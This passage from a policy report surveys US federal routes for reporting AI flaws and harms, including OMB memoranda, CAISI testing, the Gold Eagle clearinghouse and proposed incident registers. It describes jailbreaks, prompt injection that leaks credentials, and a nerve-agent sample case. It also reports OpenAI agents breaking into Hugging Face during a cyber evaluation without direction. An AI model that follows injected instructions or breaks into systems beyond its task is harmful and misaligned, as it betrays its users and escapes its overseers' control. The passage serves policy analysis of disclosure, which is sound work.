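An outside researcher cannot readily use this route for any of the four reports. CAISI's agreements are with developers, and its announcements do not invite the public to submit flaws. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the nearest substitute, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. CAISI helped design the analysis and was due to receive data that included the participants' attacks.

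A researcher who had found the flaw in Report B could have entered a similar attack, and CAISI might eventually have seen it. But the competition covered only hijacking, in scenarios the organizers chose. Outside such events, the researcher would have to report the flaw to the developer. Anthropic thinks public bug bounties complement government testing, because they bring in many varied reports while specialists look for subtler attacks.

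### Confidential reports or a public record

Secrecy gives a developer time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. It also improves testing, because a company that expected every result to appear in the news would be less willing to share documents explaining how its filters work or a version of its model without safeguards. Testers would find fewer flaws without these. Some details should stay private even after a fix, since a jailbreak for one model may work on others.

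Testing models and reporting privately to developers also benefits the government. UK AISI says this work is meant to help developers strengthen their systems and give governments a better understanding of the risks. Officials can learn what an unreleased model can do months before the public does.

One argument for a public record is that other developers' models may have the same flaw. In its analysis of the competition, CAISI found families of attacks that worked on several models, and attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. A private report to one company can therefore leave other companies exposed. CERT/CC tries to warn every vendor affected by a shared software flaw, but CAISI's public descriptions of its agreements include no such step.

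Buyers also need information. The Associated Press compares AI testing with federal crash tests, whose results the government publishes. A hospital choosing an AI assistant can look up how well DeepSeek's models resisted hijacking in 2025, but it can't see most of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or commission from vendors they select. Publishing more of CAISI's evaluations could partly fill that gap.

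Publication would also make interference easier to notice. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could alter or soften findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the center more money and influence. The center has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

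Coordinated disclosure already offers a compromise for software, and CAISI could follow it. After each fix, CAISI could publish the product's name, the type of flaw, its likely effects, and the dates of the report and the fix, while leaving out the method of attack. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent flaws contains most of this information and does not seem to have harmed the company. For now, the developer usually decides whether such an account is made public.

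## Rules on reporting bad outputs from AI that agencies buy

The federal government buys a lot of AI and can write reporting duties into its contracts. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules that agencies follow when they buy and use AI. Under Presidents Biden and Trump, these rules have covered how AI behaves as well as whether it is secure. But they apply only to the government's own AI, and most reports would stay with the agency and its vendor.

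Five OMB memoranda deal with reports of AI flaws.

| Memorandum | Subject | Reports it provides for |
|---|---|---|
| **M-24-10** (March 2024) | Using AI that affects rights or safety | Feedback and appeals, from affected people to the agency |
| **M-24-18** (September 2024) | Buying AI | Serious incidents, from the vendor to the agency |
| **M-25-21** (April 2025) | Using "high-impact" AI | Feedback and appeals, from users and the public to the agency |
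| **M-25-22** (April 2025) | Buying AI | No required incident reports from vendors |
| **M-26-04** (December 2025) | Buying large language models | Outputs that break two principles, from users to the vendor and the agency |

### Monitoring and appeals under M-24-10

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, followed from Executive Order 14110 and set minimum practices for two kinds of AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if an agency relied mainly on its output for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to essential services. A program that ranks applicants for public housing would qualify. AI was "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect human life or well-being (including mental health), the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

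From December 1, 2024, agencies had to follow the minimum practices or stop using the AI, unless they had an extension or a waiver. Before using a system, they had to assess its risks, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review it. Afterward, they had to monitor it for declining performance and changes in its effect on rights and safety, with a human review at least once a year. They were also supposed to defend the system against "AI-specific exploits", and OMB pointed them to NIST's taxonomy of attacks for examples. If the risks became unacceptable and the agency could not reduce them enough, it had to stop using the system as soon as practicable.

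People affected by rights-impacting AI had further protections. If a fraud detection program wrongly flagged a claim for benefits, the agency had to notify the claimant of the decision, explain how to contact the agency and, where practicable, let the claimant ask a person to reconsider. The appeal would also alert the agency to a possible flaw. OMB also required agencies to seek feedback from affected communities.

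This information went mainly to the agency. OMB could ask how an agency was carrying out the minimum practices, and a council of agency officials was to share lessons on responding to AI incidents that might have harmed someone. But the minimum practices did not require the agency to tell the developer, or other agencies using the same program, about the widow's case.

### The 72-hour clause in M-24-18

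Six months later, in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), OMB told agencies to require vendors to report AI incidents as part of their contracts. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, signed the memorandum on September 24, and it became public on October 3 with the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024).

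Under the clause, a vendor would need a process for identifying serious AI incidents and malfunctions and disclosing them to the agency. The vendor would have to disclose an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, or in "a timely manner", depending on its severity. Each agency would decide what counted as serious. Young's examples included loss of life, major damage to property, the failure of an agency's mission, and unintended outcomes that directly harm rights or safety.

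None of these examples requires an attacker. OMB added the clause to existing duties to report cybersecurity incidents and breaches of personal data, so it treated an AI malfunction as worth reporting in its own right. CISA's playbook, published less than four months later, excluded the same kinds of harm unless they also involved a security threat.

The clause applied only to AI that affected rights or safety, and agencies had to include it only "to the greatest extent practicable". A vendor that did not monitor its product closely might never form the belief that triggered the reporting deadline. Agencies could also set different criteria, so the same malfunction might count as serious at one but not at another. OMB expected agencies to work together to reduce such differences. It also wanted them, where practicable, to make it easier for outsiders and the public to discover and report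 AI incidents, but it did not name an office to receive those reports.

M-24-18 did more than M-24-10 to spread information between agencies. Agencies' chief AI officers were to choose what material to collect for the whole executive branch and to consider including "issues discovered in procured AI", especially in generative models that many agencies use. For example, if the Labor Department found that a popular assistant misquoted regulations, the Treasury might hear about it.

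OMB had separate rules for general-purpose generative AI, such as a chatbot for an agency's whole staff. Vendors had to use best practices to prevent toxic, false, illegal, violent or otherwise harmful content and to document their tests, including what red teams had found. Young encouraged agencies to ask for tests on nine kinds of risk, including information about chemical and biological weapons, dangerous recommendations, and problems in how people relate to AI, which NIST takes to include emotional entanglement. Agencies could accept AISI's test documents as part of the evidence.

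OMB replaced the memorandum on April 3, 2025, only four months after the December 1, 2024, deadline for agencies to bring existing contracts for rights- and safety-impacting AI into line. A vendor that agreed to the clause in those four months would normally still be bound by it until the contract changed or ended.

### What OMB kept and dropped in April 2025

The Trump administration replaced both memoranda on the same day. In its announcement, the White House (2025) quoted the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

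OMB's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets the new rules on use and merges the two earlier categories into one, "high-impact AI". AI is high-impact when an agency relies mainly on its output for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights, access to services, health and safety, infrastructure or strategic assets.

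Much of the Biden-era framework survived. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it for harmful ones, including possible violations of privacy and civil rights law. They had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following the minimum practices. Vought requires agencies to stop using any system that does not comply or whose risks they cannot properly reduce. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice but must tell OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver. Small, short pilot projects are exempt. Neither administration applied the minimum practices to intelligence agencies.

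The Federation of American Scientists described the new memorandum as similar in its elements but more flexible and more dependent on each agency. The differences affect who can report a flaw:

- **Notice.** The minimum practices no longer include telling people about adverse decisions that result from AI. The widow whose claim was flagged could still appeal, but she might not know that a program was involved.
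- **Review.** A human review at least once a year became a "periodic" review, where feasible.
- **Feedback.** Agencies must now give users and the public a way to comment on any high-impact AI, where appropriate. In 2024 the duty to seek feedback covered only rights-impacting AI, so on this point the newer rule is broader.

OMB cut more from the rules on buying AI. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), does not require vendors to disclose incidents. It encourages agencies to make vendors monitor their systems and correct "behavior defined as unacceptable". An agency could define that behavior broadly and add its own 72-hour deadline, but OMB no longer tells it to. Contracts must still let the agency evaluate the system regularly, so an agency with enough skilled staff could find malfunctions itself.

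A small change of wording may also keep test results from the public. Under M-24-18, contracts for rights- and safety-impacting AI could not stop an agency from disclosing its test results. Vought's M-25-22 bars only terms that would stop an agency from disclosing results "internally", so a vendor could ask for a contract that keeps them inside the government. M-25-22 also set up a shared online library for agencies, but it suggests contents such as standard contract clauses and negotiated prices, and does not mention faults that agencies have found.

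### How the 2025 principles define a bad output

On July 23, 2025, the day the White House published the AI Action Plan, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which concerns large language models that agencies buy. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI. It defines DEI in AI to include suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex.

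The order, as published in the Federal Register (2025), lists some of the outputs that prompted it. One model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. Another told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

OMB put the order into practice in December with M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the order's two principles:

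- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully. It must give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its outputs, unless the user asks for such a judgment or can readily see it.

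The truth-seeking principle covers much more than politics. An invented court decision given to a government lawyer would violate it, as would a confident answer about a drug when the studies conflict. OMB notes in a footnote that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. The rule therefore gives federal employees a way to report hallucinations, which security channels usually reject.

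Neutrality is harder to judge from a single answer. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of the debate over gun laws and gets mostly arguments for one side. The cause might be a deliberate choice by the developer, an imbalance in the training data, or the wording of the question. The employee can report the answer whatever the cause, but the ban on building partisan judgments into the AI covers only deliberate choices.

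### Where reports under M-26-04 go

Vought requires agencies to ask for a feedback mechanism in every new solicitation for a language model, so that users can tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles. A general email inbox is enough. Agencies should also add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them.

OMB also told agencies to create their own process by March 11, 2026, for employees and other agency users to report such outputs. An employee who receives a false answer could report it to the vendor, the agency or both. The agency can put pressure on the vendor, because OMB advises making compliance a condition of payment. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract.

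The memorandum does not require vendors or agencies to forward the reports to OMB, CAISI or other agencies, or to publish how many they receive. It is unclear whether any agency has released figures or whether all agencies met the March deadline. If six agencies receive the same false answer from one model, each may treat it as an isolated mistake, and only the vendor could notice the pattern.

Agencies often buy AI through resellers or as part of a larger software package, so a report of a bad output may reach the reseller but not the developer. OMB warns that corrections in these cases depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

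OMB collects information about where agencies use AI, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to report each high-impact use individually. Officials could learn from this that a department uses AI to review benefit claims, but listing a use is different from reporting a wrong decision.

### Supporters and critics of the principles

The administration presents the principles as requirements for AI that the government buys. In the Federal Register text, it accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate private companies' models, but argues that the government must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. Agencies set quality standards for other products, and an employee who relies on a false answer may make a bad decision about someone's benefits. In the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government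 contracts*, Vought says the aim is to increase trust in AI.

Under the memorandum, an agency may request the results of bias tests if it thinks the basic documents are not enough. The newspaper also reported a stricter rule, that OMB had directed vendors to measure and disclose political bias.

Critics object to both what the order targets and how it is enforced. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) reads the order as prohibiting models that incorporate or promote DEI and related concepts, including unconscious bias and systemic racism. If that reading is right, the order imposes its own political view in the name of neutrality.

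The two principles are narrower than this reading suggests. An assistant that explains research on unconscious bias when asked does not obviously violate either. But the order gives DEI as its leading example of harmful ideology, and a vendor that wants to keep its contract might train a model to avoid the subject. That could make the model's answers less complete, which would conflict with the truth-seeking principle.

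Hickok (2026) criticizes the enforcement rather than directly supporting either side of that argument, faulting OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The text of M-26-04 supports much of this criticism. The bias evaluations it mentions are the vendor's own, and agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. However, M-25-22 directs agencies to test AI products before buying them, to the greatest extent practicable, so they do not have to rely entirely on vendors' results.

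Disagreements over particular answers may be harder to resolve than either side suggests. Two employees could report the same summary of abortion law, one because it seems to favor abortion rights and the other because it seems to oppose them. OMB gives agencies no method for deciding who is right.

### The four sample reports in a federal agency

These rules apply only to AI that agencies use or buy, so we now assume that each problem in the sample reports arises at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

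**Report A** would go to the department's security staff. If the poisoned package infected a contractor's systems, the rules on cybersecurity incidents would apply, and OMB left them in place in 2024 and 2025. The AI memoranda would cover the package mainly if it made a system malfunction.

**Report B** is also a security incident. Both administrations told agencies to watch for attacks on their riskier AI systems, but an ordinary email assistant would probably not affect rights or safety enough to count as one. The new feedback inbox is also a poor fit, because sending out a password in response to a hidden instruction does not involve a false or politically biased answer.

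In **Report C**, a VA employee gets the department's general chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. Under M-24-18, the vendor would have had to use best practices to prevent harmful content, and the department could have asked to see the vendor's tests of the chatbot on chemical weapons. The 72-hour clause probably would not have applied to a general chatbot. Oddly, the chatbot would violate M-26-04's truth-seeking principle only if its instructions were inaccurate.

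**Report D** fits better here than in most federal channels, if the VA had bought the chatbot to support patients' treatment. Under the 2024 rules, the chatbot would probably have counted as safety-impacting, and the vendor would have had to tell the VA within about 72 hours of learning that the chatbot had harmed a veteran. Under the 2025 rules, it would probably count as high-impact. The veteran's family could send feedback to the VA, and the VA would have to monitor the chatbot and stop using it if the agency could not reduce the danger. But OMB no longer requires contracts to make the vendor disclose the harm. The inbox for biased or untruthful outputs would cover the case only if the chatbot had also made a false claim, such as that going weeks without food is safe.

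If the veteran had downloaded the same chatbot from an app store, none of the five memoranda would apply.

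## The 2026 clearinghouse order and the White House task force

OMB's purchasing rules cover only AI that the government uses. On June 2, 2026, President Trump addressed AI in the wider market with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order created a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to powerful models. In September, six companies signed an accord on how they would check their own work, and a White House task force has since set deadlines for it. None of these measures appears to require anyone to report harmful model behavior.

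### The clearinghouse in the June order

Most of the order concerns defending computer systems. CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including powerful AI models where appropriate.

Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose whether to take part. The clearinghouse has three jobs:

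- coordinating the search for software vulnerabilities, so that participants don't all scan the same code
- finding vulnerabilities and confirming that they are real
- deciding which ones to fix first, and coordinating the fixes and the distribution of patches.

The "AI" in the clearinghouse's name refers mainly to the tools people use to find vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse exists for reports such as a memory error that a bank's model finds while scanning an open-source program. If the bank's customer service chatbot invents an interest rate, that is an AI flaw, but there is no software vulnerability to confirm and no patch to distribute.

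The two kinds of report overlap when an AI product has an ordinary security hole. The order does not exclude software that contains a model, so it could cover a report about a hole like the one in MathGPT, the example from CISA's playbook. A jailbreak would be much harder to fit under the order, which mentions only software vulnerabilities and does not define them.

### How Gold Eagle handles a report

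The administration announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days after the order's deadline. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, officials were still building a way to send the details to the people who needed them without leaks.

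Reports arrive through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform run by the Carnegie Mellon institute that also operates CERT/CC. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* described the platform as new. But CISA said in August that Gold Eagle augments VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov, and CISA tells people to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure. Gold Eagle is therefore better understood as software and staff added to an existing channel.

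A spokesperson for the institute described the process to Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). VINCE receives the reports, and software, some of it AI, analyzes and ranks them. CERT/CC then receives the results and may begin coordinated disclosure. At the launch, a White House official said that engineers from industry and government would work together on the fixes and use Anthropic's Mythos and similar models to look for more vulnerabilities.

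Gold Eagle is not meant for attacks in progress. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to keep reporting those through existing incident channels and to check whether the 2015 Act protects what they share. The White House official said the whole effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act, which is again close to expiring.

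Existing information sharing centers can join Gold Eagle. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* tells members that WaterISAC is taking part and will pass on information relevant to water companies. Gold Eagle thus does some of the work people expected of the AI-ISAC, but mostly for flaws in ordinary software.

### Doubts about the clearinghouse

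A month after the launch, the specialists Cybersecurity Dive interviewed were skeptical. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said that coordinating scans works only for participants, and that researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like and reporting directly to the software's maintainers. Dan Lorenc of the software security company Chainguard thought the plan to validate reports was already a little dated, because companies had become better at separating real flaws from a model's false reports.

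They saw more value in telling people about patches. A small utility may not know that its control system contains a faulty open-source component, or which of fifty updates to install first. Federal agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting and can advise the utility accordingly.

The decision to have the Treasury lead drew the most criticism. The department has some connection to the subject, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But Moussouris pointed out that researchers and vendors have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and CISA, not with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA instead, since Congress had already given it this role. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell security products, and Chainguard has its own project for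 coordinating vulnerabilities, so they have some stake in the size of the federal effort.

CERT/CC already declines some valid cases, and Moussouris said it did not have enough funded analysts for a program of Gold Eagle's size. If thousands of machine-generated reports about ordinary software arrive through VINCE, a report about a flaw in an AI assistant could wait behind them for weeks.

A large store of unpatched vulnerabilities would also attract criminals and foreign spies. Someone who broke into VINCE could learn of flaws in many companies' products at once, whereas a break-in at a single vendor would expose only the bug reports that vendor holds.

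It is unclear how many vulnerabilities Gold Eagle had confirmed or helped fix by December 2026. Moussouris had urged the administration to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the clearinghouse had helped.

### Early access to "covered frontier models"

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models perform advanced cyber tasks, in consultation with the Commerce Department and White House officials. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

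The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is likely to be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be earlier than the public release, although some news reports describe them as a review before public release. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement.

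Testing what a model can do is a better measure of danger than the computing threshold in Biden's 2023 order. But that order made its threshold public and reporting mandatory, while outsiders cannot see the new threshold and developers can decline to take part.

The published text provides for tests of what a model can do, not how it behaves. A model might score highly because it can break into a simulated company network, but the score would not show whether it would refuse a criminal's request to do so or attempt a break-in that nobody requested. Officials with early access could look into both questions, and CAISI has tested safeguards under its own agreements with developers, but the order does not require such tests or any report of their results. Abilities in chemistry or biology do not affect whether a model is covered.

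A White House official told The Next Web that the framework was complete by the August 1 deadline, but *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were reviewing a draft in Washington on August 4. The framework remains unpublished, though it is not classified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology with secret, voluntary rules.

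The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them and avoid review. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, because a researcher who found a dangerous jailbreak in a covered model would benefit from knowing whether the framework names an official to contact.

### The Fable 5 jailbreak

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to respond to a jailbreak. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners working on cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

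Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government "became aware" of Amazon's report and on June 12 barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both for everyone. Officials let some American organizations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic says that weaker models, including competitors', could produce the same results, and that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports the administration's account, given by David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's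 council of science and technology advisers. Sacks said that officials had warned the company and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

Each side's account favors that side, and neither describes how Amazon's findings reached the government, so future researchers can't learn a procedure from the case.

Anthropic has since made promises that partly fill this gap. It said it would notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its new safeguards for testing, and take part in the clearinghouse. It also opened a program through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, for people who find cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. These steps are close to the disclosure practice NIST recommended in draft AI 800-1, plus reporting to the government. But this is one company's pledge, and the company decides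 which jailbreaks are significant.

Anthropic is drafting a shared method for making that decision with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain.** How much more can someone do with the jailbroken model than with tools that are already available?
- **Breadth.** For how many different kinds of attack does the technique work?
- **Ease of use.** Does it work on the first attempt, or only after a skilled person has tried many times?
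- **Discoverability.** Is the technique already circulating online, or does finding it take specialist knowledge?

A common score would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the administration seem to have disagreed mostly about the first question. The scale is better for rating attacks than accidents, because it gives no obvious way to rate a chatbot that harms its user when no one has tried to get around its safeguards.

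### The September accord and the task force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and board scrutiny. The "Super Intelligence" in the accord's name means AI in general, not only machines that exceed human intelligence.

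The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, although the White House was considering giving it legal force. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more critically, as a call for companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

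The accord could still uncover harmful model behavior. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on controls, audits and board oversight, which are not necessarily limited to cybersecurity. For example, an auditor might ask how many users complained that a chatbot had encouraged them to hurt themselves, and tell the board if nobody had read the complaints. But the published descriptions do not mention a duty to send such findings to the government, other developers or the public.

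The accord's effect depends largely on details that the administration has yet to settle. Reuters reported on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. If those standards include a public complaint process, the accord could help users more than the clearinghouse does. If they cover only model theft and dangerous abilities, each company will decide for itself how to handle most everyday harms.

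| Measure | Deadline | Publicly known result by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Directives on civilian agencies' cyber defense** | July 2, 2026 | CISA issued a directive on fixing the riskiest flaws first |
| **Clearinghouse** | July 2, 2026 | Receiving reports by mid-July, with results unclear |
| **Classified tests and early-access framework** | August 1, 2026 | Framework complete, according to the White House, but unpublished |
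| **Company safety teams and outside auditors** | December 31, 2026 | Not yet due |
| **Minimum standards for internal controls** | January 31, 2027 | Not yet due |

In November, the White House task force discussed legal protection for infrastructure operators that report AI-powered attacks. A power company might tell the government, for example, that an intruder had used AI agents to search its network. That would help other power companies prepare, but the report would be about a criminal's use of AI, which need not involve a flaw in the model. The talks produced no new reporting rule.

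In October, early in the project, Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen." Its staff may be contributing out of public view, and the agency helps to run Gold Eagle. But CISA already has the forms, analysts and industry contacts for receiving reports of attacks, so a task force that wants more of those reports would normally start with CISA.

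### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Forlini reported that OpenAI confirmed the break-in and that Anthropic later confirmed three similar ones by its own models. The incident is a good test of the federal channels because it involved both a security breach at Hugging Face and behavior that OpenAI did not want from its agents, two categories that the channels are meant to keep separate.

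Hugging Face could have reported the intrusion to CISA or the FBI, as it would any other. OpenAI was better placed to explain why its agents had broken in and whether they might do it again. It is unclear which federal body, if any, received a report from either company.

Neither of the new voluntary arrangements was well suited to the whole incident. Gold Eagle could have taken a report of any software vulnerability involved, but not of the attack or the agents' conduct. The early-access tests would show that a model could carry out a break-in, but OpenAI presumably knew that already, since it was testing the agents' cyber abilities. The June order's section on crime doesn't fit well either, because it is aimed at people who use AI to break into computers, and prosecutors generally have to prove that someone intended the intrusion.

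In October, CISA and NSA issued voluntary guidance on test environments. The Hugging Face break-in also counts as a control incident under the two agencies' joint guidance with NIST, because the AI agents acted without an outside attacker directing them. In that joint guidance, the agencies advise developers to notify the government. This is the closest federal guidance has come to asking developers for reports of model behavior, though a company can ignore the advice without penalty.

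### The four sample reports under the 2026 measures

The clearinghouse is a good place to report the poisoned software package in **Report A**, because open-source developers take part in the clearinghouse and its engineers could help remove the malicious code and alert the companies that had installed the package. But the theft of the access keys is an attack in progress, so the victims should also report it through CISA's incident forms.

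**Report B**, the prompt injection that leaks credentials, could enter through VINCE as a vulnerability in the email assistant. The clearinghouse might add little after that, because if the assistant runs on its developer's servers, the developer can change it there and customers have no patch to install. Gold Eagle would help more if many companies had built the same faulty open-source component into their own assistants.

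How the nerve agent jailbreak in **Report C** would be handled depends on which company made the model. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, and a working route to a chemical weapon would surely be significant. But its HackerOne program for Fable 5 covers only cyber jailbreaks, so the finder would need to use another of the company's channels. Neither the order nor the accord's published terms require a report from a developer that has made no such promise. The government could still intervene if it heard about the jailbreak some other way, as it did with Fable 5.

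**Report D**, about a companion chatbot that encourages a user to stop eating, falls outside both the clearinghouse and the cyber tests. If one of the six signatories made the chatbot, that company's new safety team or auditor might examine the case, but the accord's published terms don't provide a contact for the user's family. If a smaller company made it, the accord would not apply.

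## Proposals for a federal register of AI incidents

Since 2024, officials, members of Congress and researchers have proposed ways to record harm caused by AI alongside security flaws. Some would give the family in Report D, or someone writing on their behalf, somewhere to report what happened. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills. The broadest proposals leave reporting voluntary, and the bills that would require it cover only the most serious risks from the most powerful models.

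### The Commerce Department's accountability report

The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) made an early proposal in March 2024. Its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) is mainly known for recommending independent audits of AI systems. NTIA's fact sheet adds that the federal government could maintain registries of high-risk AI deployments, audits and "AI adverse incidents".

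*New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, gives more detail, listing a national database of adverse incidents and "a platform for receiving reports". The platform would matter more than the database to the family in D, because an agency could fill a database from news stories without accepting reports from the public.

NTIA advises on policy and cannot order other agencies to build a database. No agency appears to have acted on the idea. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, quoted in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), objected to the emphasis on regulation and argued that voluntary frameworks adapt better to a fast-changing technology. This objection is stronger against compulsory audits than against a register, which can be voluntary, as it was in both bills that followed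 that year.

### The Secure AI Act of 2024

On May 1, 2024, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have given NIST a year to set up a voluntary public database, in coordination with CISA, for two kinds of incident:

- **Security incidents** are events that make it easier for a third party to extract information about an AI system, or to manipulate it in order to subvert the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an adjacent one.
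- **Safety incidents** are events that increase the risk that an AI system will cause physical or psychological harm, or will endanger human life, health, property or the environment.

A safety incident does not have to involve an attacker, so Report D qualifies. The senators listed what an incident might endanger, and eight months later CISA gave the same list when it described what its playbook did not cover.

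An event can also be a safety incident if nobody was hurt. The jailbreak in Report C increases the risk of physical harm as soon as the model explains how to make the nerve agent, even if the user does nothing with the answer. NIST could have recorded the jailbreak as a safety incident without deciding whether a safeguard is a security control.

In a summary of the bill, Warner and Tillis (2024) argued that recording near misses as well as incidents helps organizations spot trends and prevent repeats, and that incident reporting had strengthened aviation's safety culture.

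NIST would have admitted only incidents that showed a "material" risk. It would have prioritized incidents involving AI in critical infrastructure, severe effects on the country's people or economy, or widely used systems. Harm to a single user would have been more likely to qualify if it came from a popular chatbot than from an obscure one. NIST would have grouped all reports of one incident under a single identifier and kept the people affected anonymous unless they agreed to be named.

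The bill would have let companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers submit information. It did not mention private individuals, so the family might have needed an eating disorder charity to report the case for them. NIST could also have used public reports, such as a newspaper article about it.

The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no later action. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

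### Ross's 2024 bill

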